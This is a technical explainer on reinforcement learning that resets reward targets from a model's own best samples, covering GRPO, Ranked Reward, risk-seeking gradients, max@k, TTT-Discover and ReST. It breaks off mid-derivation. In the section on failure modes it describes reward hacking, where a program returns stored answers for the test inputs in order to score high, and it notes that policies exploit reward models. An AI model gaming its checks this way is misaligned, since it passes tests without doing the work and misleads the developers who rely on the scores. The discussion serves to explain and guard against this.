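# Reward targets reset from a model's own best samples in iterative training

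## What does it mean to reset a reward target from a model's own best samples?

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. First, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection of writing. Then, in post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions, follow instructions or write code that runs. Part of post-training is imitating examples that people wrote. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

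Some forms of reinforcement learning use the model's best recent outputs to set the standard for what counts as good in the next round. This standard is a *best-sample target*. It might be a score to beat, a set of outputs to imitate, or a number such as the length of the shortest correct answer. Best-sample targets are attractive because they can get harder to meet as the model improves, without anyone having to write harder problems or better reference answers.

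### One prompt, eight outputs

In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) reduce most current methods to one loop: pick some prompts, have the model generate responses, label each response good or bad, and fine-tune the model on the result. Resetting a target adds a step between labelling and fine-tuning. Apart from choosing the prompts, the loop then has four steps: sample, score, set the target, and train.

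In a simple example, a prompt asks for a short program, and ten tests check each program the model writes. In the first step, the model writes eight programs, which differ because a language model draws its words at random from probabilities it computes. A model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs is called a *policy*, and training changes those probabilities. The eight programs form a *group*, the set of outputs sampled for one prompt in one training step. The *anchor* is the version of the model that wrote them and whose samples will define the target.

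The second step is to run the tests. Suppose the programs pass 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 2 of them. A test suite is one kind of *verifier*, a program that checks an output against a fixed rule. For a mathematics problem, the verifier compares the final answer with a known one. A poem or a piece of advice can't be checked this way, so developers train a *reward model*, typically by fine-tuning a language model on people's judgements of which output is better, and use its predicted score as the reward. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, calls this signal "at best a proxy objective". The description also applies to verifiers, though less strongly, because a program can pass every test in a suite and fail one outside it. Both kinds of score are *proxy rewards*, meaning that they stand in for the quality somebody wants.

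Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used verifiers for mathematics, code and logic, and avoided reward models on those tasks because they had seen policies exploit reward models in large-scale training. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and they used the preference-based reward only in the final 400.

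The third step sets the target, and the same eight programs can yield quite different targets. A threshold that only the top quarter of the group clears falls between 5 and 7 passes, such as 6. An imitation set made up of the single best output contains only the program with 9 passes. A length goal could come from the shortest program with at least 7 passes. If the 9-pass program has 60 lines and the 7-pass program has 35, that goal is 35 lines, taken from the worse of the two programs.

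In the fourth step, an optimiser updates the model's parameters. With an imitation set, the update makes the chosen outputs more probable, just as it would if a person had written them. With a reward, the update follows a *policy gradient*, in which each output contributes the direction in parameter space that makes it more probable, multiplied by a weight. The output becomes more likely if its weight is positive and less likely if it is negative. The updated model then samples again.

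### Group-relative policy optimisation

Where do the weights come from? Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) the workhorse of current reasoning training with verifiers, and Guo and colleagues used it for DeepSeek-R1 with 16 outputs per question. For a group with rewards r₁ to rₙ, GRPO weights output i by its *group-relative advantage*:

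Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

Here std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. The eight programs' rewards have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so the program with 9 passes gets an advantage of (9 − 5)/2 = 2. The table compares these weights with a threshold reward, which gives +1 above the bar and −1 below it, and with imitation of the best output.

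| Tests passed | Reward minus group mean | GRPO advantage | Threshold reward, bar at 6 | In the imitation set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +4 | +2 | +1 | yes |
| 7 | +2 | +1 | +1 | no |
| 5 (two programs) | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |
| 4 (three programs) | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | no |
| 2 | −3 | −1.5 | −1 | no |

Two further parts of GRPO restrain the updates. The method divides the new policy's probability for an output by the anchor's, and caps the gain from pushing that ratio outside a band around 1. It also subtracts a penalty proportional to the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the policy and a reference model. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probability distribution has moved from the reference's. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's. It is zero when the two agree everywhere,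 and it grows when the policy favours outputs that the reference would hardly ever produce.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this penalty is needed when a reward model was trained on the reference model's outputs. Such a reward model is accurate only on similar outputs, so the policy should stay close to the reference model. A rule-based verifier doesn't have this limitation, so Liu and colleagues drop the penalty when they use one.

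### What moves, by which statistic, and in which direction

The target being reset can be a threshold, a set of outputs to imitate, or a numeric goal. A threshold turns a graded score into pass or fail, and *Ranked Reward* (2018) sets its threshold at a percentile of recent rewards. With an imitation set, the reward is used only to select the outputs. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic version called RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which samples n responses per prompt, keeps those with the highest reward, and trains the model to make them more probable. Best-of-n distillation also uses an imitation set. *Best-of-n* means sampling n outputs and keeping the one with the highest score, and the distilled model learns to produce outputs like these in one attempt. A numeric goal is a value in the reward formula that the model is trained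 to match. ShorterBetter, for example, takes its length goal from the shortest correct answer in a group of samples.

They also differ in the statistic they use. If the best of the eight programs had passed 10 tests instead of 9, the maximum would rise by one point and the mean by one eighth of a point, while the threshold for the top quarter would not change. The maximum also depends on the number of outputs drawn, because extra draws can raise it but never lower it, whereas the mean of eighty programs is, on average, the same as the mean of eight.

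A *tracking target* depends only on recent outputs, so it falls when they get worse. A *best-so-far target* is based on the best output ever seen, so it can rise but never fall. If the best program so far passed 9 tests and the best in the next group passes 7, a tracking maximum drops to 7, while a best-so-far maximum stays at 9, even if that result was a fluke.

Much of this method has no effect when the verifier returns only right or wrong. The best reward in any group with a correct answer is 1 in every round, so the target stays the same. The correct answers that the model copies do change, because a slightly different policy writes them each round. Resetting the target matters when scores are graded, as with tests passed, running time, length, or a reward model's score.

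### Why a moving baseline is not a moving target

A line of algebra shows that GRPO doesn't reset its target at every step, even though its group mean rises as the model improves. Once the average program passes 7 tests, a program that passes 6 gets a negative weight, though it would have gotten a positive one a few rounds earlier.

Write π(y) for the probability of output y and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. A policy gradient averages the reward times ∇ log π(y). Subtract a number b, called a *baseline*, from every reward, and the average loses this term:

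E[b · ∇ log π(y)] = b · Σ π(y) ∇ log π(y) = b · ∇ Σ π(y) = b · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so the gradient of the sum is zero. The baseline therefore changes only the noise in the estimate, and a good baseline reduces it. This holds as long as b is independent of the output whose reward it adjusts. As Han and Hu (2026) note in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, the baseline for one output may depend on all the other outputs in the group, because the policy draws them independently. So the baseline can be either the mean reward of the other seven programs or the highest reward among them.

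GRPO's mean breaks the condition because it includes the output being compared, but this is harmless. *What Broke & Why* (2026) likens it to grading on a curve that includes your own score. Bay and Yearick show that the reward minus the group mean always equals (n − 1)/n times the reward minus the mean of the others. For example, the program with 9 passes is about 4.57 above the average of the other seven, which is 31/7, or about 4.43. Seven eighths of that difference is 4, the figure in the table. Because the factor is the same for every output, the expected gradient shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n but keeps its direction, and a slightly larger learning rate makes up for the shrinkage. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) derives the same result for models that write code over several turns.

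Only the mean has this convenient property. If we instead subtract the group's maximum, taken over all samples including the current one, the same algebra gives the ordinary gradient minus 1/n times the gradient of the expected best score. The update then reduces the incentive to produce outstanding outputs, which changes the objective, probably in an unwanted way.

A threshold inside the reward changes the objective. If the reward is +1 above 6 passes and −1 below, the expected reward is twice the probability of clearing the threshold, minus 1, and no longer depends on the average number of passes. Suppose one policy's programs always pass 5 tests, while another's pass 7 half of the time and none the other half. The first policy has the higher average, 5 to 3.5, but the second has the higher expected reward because it clears the threshold half of the time and the first never does. With a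 threshold of 8, both policies always receive −1. Subtracting a baseline can't reverse the ranking of policies this way, because the baseline cancels out of the expected gradient. GRPO doesn't undo the reversal when it receives the +1s and −1s, because it subtracts the group mean after the threshold has been applied.

Dividing by the standard deviation is a milder change. Every advantage within a group has the same divisor, so the outputs keep their order. But the divisor differs between prompts. When nearly all answers to a prompt are right, or nearly all are wrong, the standard deviation is small and the division inflates that prompt's weight. Liu and colleagues call this a question-level difficulty bias and remove the division in their variant, Dr. GRPO.

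For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick calculate the exact size of the update. If k of n answers are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(k(n − k))/n, and GRPO's update is σ times the contrast between the right and wrong answers. Without GRPO's division by σ, the update is σ² times that contrast. So, for contrasts of equal size, a prompt with one correct answer in eight has 66% as much weight as an evenly split one under GRPO, and 44% as much without the division. A prompt whose eight answers are all right or all wrong has no weight under either rule. Bay and Yearick calculate from the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous in this way.

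Davis and Recht express the same reweighting as a choice of objective. Let p be the probability of a correct answer to a prompt. A plain policy gradient maximises the average of p over prompts. GRPO approximately maximises the average of the arcsine of √p, and imitation of correct samples approximately maximises the average of log p. All three functions rise with p, so they give the same ranking of policies on a single problem. They differ in how much success on an easy problem is worth giving up for success on a hard one. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine or the log to p itself.

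It is unclear whether the division matters much in practice. Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems and found that it made little difference, and that GRPO's gain over a plain policy gradient came mostly from ignoring prompts on which every response was wrong. Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while the version without the division stalled on them, but their 6,000 prompts were simulated coins with adjustable biases, and they did not test a language model.

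### Three ways for the loop to go wrong

A best-sample target can be too high for the policy to reach often. In the example, the best program passed 9 tests and the average program passed 5. Suppose the target becomes 9 and the policy reaches it once in twenty attempts. Then in about two-thirds of groups of eight, no program reaches it (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). All eight programs in such a group earn −1, which is also the group mean, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal. A tracking target would fall after a few such rounds, but a best-so-far target would stay at 9.

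The highest-scoring output may not be the best one. For example, the program with 9 passes might recognise the inputs printed in the prompt and return stored answers. This is an *exploit*, an output that earns a high proxy reward without the quality that is wanted. Selection by maximum score can easily pick exploits because they reliably score high. If the stored-answer program then sets the reward target or fills the imitation set, programs with 7 passes that actually compute their answers count as failures.

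*Drift* is a change over repeated rounds in behaviour that the reward did not measure. A model trained on its chosen outputs also copies their length, style and habits, and the next round samples from that model. Xiong and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, fell much faster in RAFT++, a refined version of RAFT that trains only on the highest-scoring responses, than in GRPO. RAFT++ learned faster for roughly the first 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. A *collapse* is a lasting fall in diversity, accuracy or output length during training. Developers usually limit such changes with a KL penalty on the model's distance from a reference model, but they update the reference model too. Guo and colleagues replaced theirs with the latest policy every 400 steps in a run of 10,400, so the penalty limited change within each 400-step stretch but not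 over the whole run.

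## Do rising score thresholds make a reinforcement learning agent better?

Engineers set thresholds from a program's own best samples long before anyone trained language models this way. The *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, draws samples from a probability distribution, keeps roughly the best 1% to 10%, refits the distribution to those, and repeats.

*A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) demonstrates the method with a program that guesses a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. After each guess, the program receives only the number of correct digits. At first, each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In each round, the program draws 50 strings, keeps the top tenth, and sets each digit's probability of being 1 to the share of 1s at that position among the strings it kept. The score needed to reach the top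 tenth rose from 7 in the first round to 9 in the second and 10 in the third, by which time the program had found the whole string.

In the same run, the probability that the fifth digit is 1 rose from 50% to 100% after one round. Every later string therefore had a 1 there, and no later selection could change it. The 1 happened to be right, but with a sample of only a handful of strings, a wrong digit could have become permanent in the same way.

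The cross-entropy method was originally used to estimate the probabilities of rare events, and that use shows why the threshold should start low. de Boer and colleagues take a small network of routes with random lengths and ask how often the shortest path is longer than 2. This happens about 1.3 times in 100,000, so 1,000 ordinary samples would most likely contain no such case. The method sets its first threshold at 0.575, the cutoff for the top tenth of the samples, and shifts the distribution towards longer paths. The next thresholds are 1.032, 1.502, 1.917 and finally 2. About a tenth of the samples clear the threshold in every round, so there are always some to learn from. The method took about 3 seconds to reach a precision that ordinary sampling reached in nearly two hours.

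### Ranked Reward

AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and go by playing against itself, always had an opponent of its own strength. It would have learned little from a much weaker or much stronger opponent, because the result would have been the same whatever move it made. Many practical problems have no opponent, so in *Ranked Reward*, Laterre and colleagues had the agent compete against its own recent scores.

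Their agent packs items into the smallest box it can. Its score is the cost of an ideal square or cube divided by the cost of the box it used. Cost means width plus height in two dimensions and surface area in three. A perfect packing scores 1. The researchers created each problem by cutting up a square or cube, so a perfect packing always existed.

In each round the agent packs 50 problems, with a tree search guided by a neural network choosing every placement. The scores go into a buffer that holds the latest 250, five rounds' worth. The algorithm then sets a threshold at a chosen percentile of the buffer, such as the 75th. A packing that scores above the threshold gets a reward of +1, and one that scores below it gets −1. The network trains on these rewards and on the moves that the search selected. As new scores replace old ones in the buffer, the threshold follows the agent's recent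 performance, which makes it a tracking target.

When a packing's score equals the threshold, Ranked Reward labels it +1 or −1 at random, so that improving still raises the agent's average reward. Suppose the agent packs every problem with a score of 0.90. The threshold is then 0.90 and every packing is a tie. If ties earned +1, the agent would already be getting the highest possible reward and could stay at 0.90 forever, because a packing that scored 0.95 would earn nothing extra. With a fair coin, a tie is worth 0 on average, while a better packing is worth +1 and a worse one −1. Labelling all ties −1 would also reward improvement, but an agent stuck at one score would then receive only −1. Perfect packings always earn +1, even when they tie, since no packing can beat them.

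### What the bin-packing experiments found

Laterre and colleagues compared thresholds at the 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles with training on the raw score. During training on ten-item problems, all three thresholds beat the raw score and the 75th percentile did best, in both two and three dimensions. The order changed when the researchers tested the trained networks, without the tree search, on problems of various sizes. Here are the mean scores for the smallest and largest problems:

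| Training reward | 2D, 10 items | 2D, 50 items | 3D, 10 items | 3D, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.762 |
| 50th percentile | 0.953 | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.838 |
| 75th percentile | 0.926 | 0.952 | 0.903 | 0.816 |
| 90th percentile | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.871 | 0.817 |

In three dimensions, every threshold beat the raw score by a wide margin. In two dimensions, the benefit was small or absent, and the network that looked best in training did worse than the raw-score network at every size. The 50th percentile was the best choice on the larger problems, though with 50 items in two dimensions it only tied the raw score.

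Laterre and colleagues explain the training results by which packings each threshold rewards. In the two-dimensional problems, a perfect packing scores 1 and the next best scores about 0.96, a difference that may hardly affect a network trained on raw scores. A threshold at the 50th percentile gives +1 to half of the recent packings, including many mediocre ones. A threshold at the 75th percentile isolates the perfect packings much sooner. At the 90th, few packings earn +1 early on, so learning starts slowly, and more bad packings remain at the end. The researchers suggest that such a high threshold resembles an opponent who is too strong, and that the resulting instability may explain why the higher thresholds gave worse final results.

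I would expect some of the benefit to come from something other than the bar's movement.

Ranking turns a narrow range of scores into rewards of +1 or −1, and it also raises the threshold for a +1 as the agent improves. The experiments support ranked rewards over raw scores on three-dimensional packing. They don't show how much of the gain depends on the rising threshold, because they don't include a fixed threshold, such as 0.95, that would also give rewards of +1 or −1.

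A shared threshold also makes the labels noisy when problems differ in difficulty, because a good packing of an awkward set of items can fall below the threshold while a careless packing of an easy set clears it. Laterre and colleagues tried having the agent play the same problem several times and comparing those attempts with each other. They saw no improvement, which they attributed to their problems being about equally hard. GRPO makes this comparison by default, since each of its groups contains attempts at the same problem.

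Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) found in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* that pooling did no harm in a small board game played with two chess kings. Their reward was the share of recent games that had ended worse for the player, and they used one ranking for all nine starting positions, although perfect play wins from some and loses from others. With only nine positions, the agent plays each one often, so the noise probably averages out. It may not average out in a collection of mathematics problems that ranges from arithmetic to olympiad questions.

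Predictions also go out of date when the threshold moves. The Ranked Reward network learns to predict +1 or −1 from the last ten rounds (500 games), and a packing that earned +1 ten rounds ago might earn −1 now. Schmidt and colleagues avoided this by training their network to predict the result of the game and the number of moves left. The program then uses the current ranking to convert that prediction into a reward, so the prediction stays valid when the ranking changes.

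### Learning only from the top fraction

Ranked Reward gives the same +1 to a packing just above the threshold and to one far above it. In *Deep Symbolic Regression*, Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) also take into account how far a sample exceeds the threshold, and ignore all samples below it. Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a set of data points. A neural network writes formulas one symbol at a time, and the reward for each formula is 1/(1 + error). Only the best formula matters at the end of a run, but an ordinary policy gradient improves the average one. They call this mismatch the "expectation problem".

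Their *risk-seeking policy gradient* maximises the average reward of the top fraction ε of outputs:

J = E[R | R ≥ R_ε]

Here R is an output's reward and R_ε is the reward that only a fraction ε of the policy's outputs reach. The gradient is

∇J = E[(R − R_ε) ∇ log π(y) | R ≥ R_ε]

With ε at one quarter and the bar at 6, the program with 9 passes in the earlier example would get a weight of 3, the one with 7 would get 1, and the other six would get 0. Those six have no direct effect on the update and become less likely only because probabilities must sum to 1.

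Subtracting any fixed baseline leaves the expected direction of an ordinary policy gradient unchanged, but here the baseline has to be R_ε. The top fraction has a fixed size, so when training makes one output in it more probable, some other output must drop out. The output that drops out is at the boundary, where the reward is R_ε, so the net gain is R − R_ε. In practice the algorithm estimates R_ε from each new batch, so the baseline moves as the model changes.

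Petersen and colleagues compared the risk-seeking gradient with an ordinary policy gradient on 12 standard formulas, using the same network and search constraints for both. They did 100 runs per formula, with 2 million candidate formulas per run, and counted a run as a success only if it found an expression exactly equivalent to the right one. The risk-seeking gradient succeeded in 83.6% of runs and the ordinary gradient in 46.7%. On x⁵ + x⁴ + x³ + x² + x, the risk-seeking gradient succeeded in 100% of runs and the ordinary gradient in 4%. The two did equally or almost equally well on three of the four formulas with sines, and both failed in every run on x⁴ − x³ + ½y² − y.

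For √x, the risk-seeking gradient found the formula in 96% of runs, against 5% for the ordinary gradient, but its mean reward over a full batch ended lower. The lower mean doesn't matter in symbolic regression, where only the best formula is used. The method is still in use. Bosso, Franzese and colleagues applied it to coupled biological oscillators in *A Machine Learning Framework for Uncovering Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamics from Noisy Data* (2026).

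Petersen and colleagues also tested a best-so-far target by keeping a queue of the best formulas found and training the network to imitate them. This version succeeded in 75.2% of runs. When they added random noise to the rewards for one formula, its results depended heavily on luck, while the risk-seeking version stayed stable. This is probably because a formula with a lucky score can stay in the queue for a long time, whereas a batch quantile is used for only one step.

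### Training language models for the best of k answers

The same mismatch arises with language models when a developer samples several answers and a verifier picks one. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Max@k*, which extends this to graded scores, is the expected highest score among k answers.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model's single answers better but its best answer out of many worse. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO, using the share of tests passed as the reward. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 0.211 to 0.257, while the share solved at least once in 128 attempts (pass@128) fell from 0.541 to 0.516. The model's outputs had become less varied, and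 some solutions it used to find occasionally had almost disappeared.

The same researchers tried rewarding only programs that passed every test. Pass@1 fell to 0.092, less than half its value before training. One would expect this when the policy seldom reaches a fixed threshold, but the result comes from one model in one set-up, and other developers have trained successfully on right-or-wrong rewards.

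*RSPO* (2025) points out that the most direct gradient for max@k gives every answer in a group the same weight, the highest reward in that group. The program with 2 passes would get as much credit as the one with 9. The effect of being grouped with a better answer averages out over enough groups, but learning is slow.

Bagirov and colleagues build on a better estimate, which uses all the smaller sets of k answers that can be drawn from the group. Each answer's new reward is proportional to the average best score of the sets that contain it. With k = 2 and the same eight programs, every pair that includes the program with 9 passes has a best score of 9, so that program's average is 9. The program with 7 passes is in one pair with a best score of 9 and six with a best score of 7, so its average is about 7.29. The average is about 5.86 for a program with 5 passes and about 5.43 for one with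 4 or 2. The new reward keeps most of the difference between the two best programs and removes the difference between 4 passes and 2, because neither is likely to be the best of a pair.

Bagirov and colleagues reuse each batch of samples for several updates, so the samples soon come from a slightly outdated policy, which they correct for. The table compares their method with ordinary reinforcement learning. It shows the average share of tests passed for one answer and for the best of 128. LiveCodeBench is a second set of programming problems.

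| Training | CodeContests, one answer | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one answer | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary, one pass over the data | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary, four passes | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |
| Max@k, one pass | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

Max@k training is designed to raise the best score among several answers, but its gains were small. After one pass on CodeContests, it scored 0.017 higher than ordinary training on the best of 128 answers and 0.031 lower on a single answer. On LiveCodeBench both differences were under 0.01, and ordinary training overtook max@k when it ran four times as long.

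The other four best-of-n methods in the comparison were simpler and did worse, all leaving the model's best-of-128 score on CodeContests below its starting value. The score fell furthest, from 0.710 to 0.647, with a method whose estimator is correct on average when the samples are fresh. The right objective is therefore not enough if its gradient is noisy or the samples are stale. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) proposes an estimator whose advantages average zero, to make such training more stable.

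### Training on one problem to find one solution

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) present an extreme version of this idea in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. Their method, TTT-Discover, trains a language model on a single open problem, then keeps the best solution and discards the model. They accept that the policy's average output may be very poor, as long as one output beats the existing record.

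The training objective is log E[e^(βR)], where the number β sets how strongly the best outputs dominate. Leaving aside a KL penalty, each output gets the weight

e^(βR) / mean(e^(βR)) − 1

With β = 0.5, the eight programs get weights of about 3.18 for 9 passes, 0.54 for 7, and between −0.43 and −0.87 for the rest. With β = 2, the program with 9 passes gets 6.85 and the one with 7 gets −0.86, so training makes the second-best program less likely. A large β makes training unstable early on, and a small one gives almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting point by limiting how far the weighting can move the policy.

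The method also keeps an archive of earlier solutions and has the model improve on them. It gives priority to solutions that score well or have led to high scores, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. Starting from past records makes the next record easier to reach, and the model doesn't have to beat them to earn a reward, as it would with a best-so-far target.

A TTT-Discover run consists of 50 steps with 512 attempts each and costs about $500 with the open model gpt-oss-120b. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, a question in number theory where a smaller bound is better, the method reached 0.380876. The best human result was 0.380927 and the previous best from an AI system was 0.380924. Drawing 25,600 samples from the same model without this training gave 0.380906, which already beat both. The method also produced a version of TriMul, a program for graphics processors, that runs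 in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. It didn't improve on the best human entries for a second such program, or on the record for one of two related inequalities.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then removed parts of the method on the TriMul task. These runtimes come from their own timing, which differs slightly from the competition's:

| Attempts start from | Training objective | Best runtime (microseconds) |
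|---|---|---|
| The initial program | None | 5,352 |
| The initial program | Average reward | 5,329 |
| The initial program | Exponential, adjusted β | 5,274 |
| Earlier solutions | None | 2,061 |
| Earlier solutions | Average reward | 1,986 |
| Earlier solutions | Exponential, fixed β | 1,484 |
| Earlier solutions | Exponential, adjusted β | 1,203 |

Reusing earlier solutions accounts for most of the improvement, and it works without any training. Training for the best output adds a great deal, while training for the average adds little. Without reusing earlier solutions, no kind of training helps much. The comparison covers one task, and the researchers note that more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

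*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (October 2026) tests whether a model can improve without changing its weights. The model writes down lessons from its attempts and reads them before trying again. This method beat test-time training in every setting tested, across three models and five mathematical tasks. With one 8-billion-parameter model in the TTT-Discover framework, it needed over 80% less computation.

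Two other systems train one model to guide another that stays fixed. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to choose a strategy for a larger model, which writes the solution. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains a model to design the search procedure for a 9-billion-parameter solver. HarnessTTT reached 0.380919 on the Erdős problem, which is better than the human record but worse than the result from TTT-Discover, which used a much larger model.

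### When the best output is the right thing to maximise

In the earlier example, one policy's programs always pass 5 tests, and the other's pass either 7 or none, with equal chance. The first policy is better for a user who takes a single program. A user who draws eight programs, runs the tests and keeps the best one gets 5 passes from the first policy and an average of 6.97 from the second. The second policy is already ahead with two draws, averaging 5.25.

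Maximising the best output makes sense for that second user, because failed attempts waste only computation and the tests identify the best one. The Erdős problem is an ideal case because, as a mathematician who reviewed the result for Yuksekgonul and colleagues noted, anyone can check it by evaluating a function at a finite set of points. When the check is weaker, the highest score is a less reliable guide to which output is best. The TriMul program is a little less clear-cut because its reviewers found that it stores numbers at reduced precision, which the competition allows but which could cause numerical errors in full workloads. For an algorithm that removes noise from gene-expression data, the reviewer warned that a better benchmark score may not lead to better biology.

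Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose reads one answer and usually can't test it. The average answer matters to that person, and the worst answers matter even more, so a policy that gives up reliability for an occasional excellent answer serves that person badly. Max@k makes this tradeoff explicit through the choice of k, which should be the number of outputs someone will actually draw and check. That number is 1 for most conversations.

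## What happens when a language model is trained repeatedly on its own best answers?

Best-of-n sampling gives the user the best of n answers, but it takes n times the compute of generating one. With best-of-n distillation, developers do the extra sampling during training instead, to teach the model to give an answer that good in a single attempt. They can then repeat the process with samples from the improved model.

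### Raising the bar for translations

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind described an early version of this loop, which has two steps. In the Grow step, the current model writes many translations of each source sentence, and a reward model scores them. In the Improve step, the model trains on the translations that score above a threshold. The researchers then raise the threshold and train the model again on the smaller set that still scores above it. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so they run several Improve steps on each batch before the model writes another.

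The first threshold has to be above the batch's average score, so that a model that imitated the surviving translations perfectly would score higher on average than before. On a scale from 0 to 1, the thresholds rose from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and finally 0.99.

The researchers chose those thresholds in advance, but also tried computing them from the samples. One version used a percentile of the scores for each source sentence, and another used a point between the mean and the highest score. Setting a separate threshold for each sentence ensures that hard sentences also supply training examples. The results were similar to those with fixed thresholds, and raising the percentile beyond the 90th helped little.

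The table shows average rewards for German-to-English translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. In every Grow step, the model wrote 100 translations of each sentence.

| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Human translations only | 70.9 |
| One Grow step, no filtering | 71.9 |
| One Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 |
| Two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 |
| Ordinary online reinforcement learning | 71.6 |

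Training on unfiltered samples added only one point, so most of the gain came from selection. Online reinforcement learning, using about as much data as one Grow step, did no better than unfiltered training. It also lost nearly 8 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while ReST's BLEU score stayed the same. A second Grow step added 5.3 points here but only 0.8 on a set of English-to-Chinese translations.

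Human raters, who scored translations from 0 to 6, agreed with the reward model that every version of ReST was better than the model trained only on human translations, but they ranked the versions differently. They rated the version with one Grow step highest, even though a second Grow step raised the reward further.

Gulcehre and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the reward model, which is less accurate on translations unlike those it was trained on. Its training data probably contained mostly good translations, and its scores for poor ones varied widely. In some hand-made tests, repeating a sentence raised the score. They suggest retraining the reward model between Grow steps on human ratings of the latest translations, but they did not try this.

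They also kept the original human translations in the training data to stop the model from moving too far from them. The developers of Llama 2 for a time trained each version only on samples from the previous version, and found that the model lost some skills.

### What one round of selection does

In *BOND* (best-of-n distillation), Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derive the exact distribution that best-of-n produces, which a model should learn if it imitates the selected answers perfectly.

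Take an output y from the anchor. Let p≤ be the probability that a random output from the anchor scores no higher than y, and p< the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n samples score no higher than y with probability p≤ⁿ, and all of them score strictly lower with probability p<ⁿ. The best sample has exactly y's score when the first is true and the second is false, so

P(the best of n has y's score) = p≤ⁿ − p<ⁿ

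If every output has a different score, this is the probability that best-of-n returns y itself. Sessa and colleagues write it as a product:

π_BoN(y) = π(y) · p≤ⁿ⁻¹ · [1 + (p</p≤) + … + (p</p≤)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here π(y) is the anchor's probability of producing y. The second factor makes poor outputs exponentially rarer as n grows. The sum in brackets, which is between 1 and n, accounts for the chance of drawing the same output more than once. With continuous scores that chance is zero and the sum is n.

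Suppose each of a model's programs passes 9, 7, 5, 4 or 2 tests, with the same frequencies as in the earlier example of eight programs. Each round replaces the model with one that perfectly imitates its best-of-2 answers.

| Tests passed | Original model | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12.5% | 23.4% | 41.4% | 65.6% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 20.3% | 27.0% | 24.3% |
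| 5 | 25.0% | 31.3% | 25.4% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 23.4% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Average passes | 5.00 | 6.06 | 7.13 | 8.11 |

Programs that pass 5 tests become more common in the first round, because they often beat programs that pass 4 or 2. They become rarer in later rounds, when most of their competitors pass more tests. No program ever passes all 10 tests, because the original model never wrote one that did. Perfect imitation only changes the proportions of outputs that the model could already produce. A real model may go beyond this, since training on good answers to one prompt can improve its answers to others.

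### Ten rounds of best-of-2

Applying best-of-n selection M times is the same as applying best-of-n^M once. Let F(s) be the probability that an output scores at most s. The best of n outputs scores at most s only if all n do, so one round turns F into Fⁿ. The second round raises Fⁿ to the nth power, giving F^(n²), and after M rounds the exponent is n^M.

Repeated best-of-2 training works like a knockout tournament. Each round pairs the winners of the previous one, so the champion after ten rounds is the best of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entrants. Ten rounds of best-of-2 therefore produce the same distribution as one round of best-of-1,024. Half of the final model's outputs would be in the top 0.07% of the original model's. Each round of training needs only two samples per prompt, whereas selecting directly from the original model's outputs would need 1,024.

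How far has the policy moved? For continuous scores, the KL divergence from the original has a simple formula. Let u be the fraction of the original model's outputs that score below a given output. For the original model, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. After best-of-N its density is N·uᴺ⁻¹, which is also the ratio of the new probability to the old. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio under the new policy:

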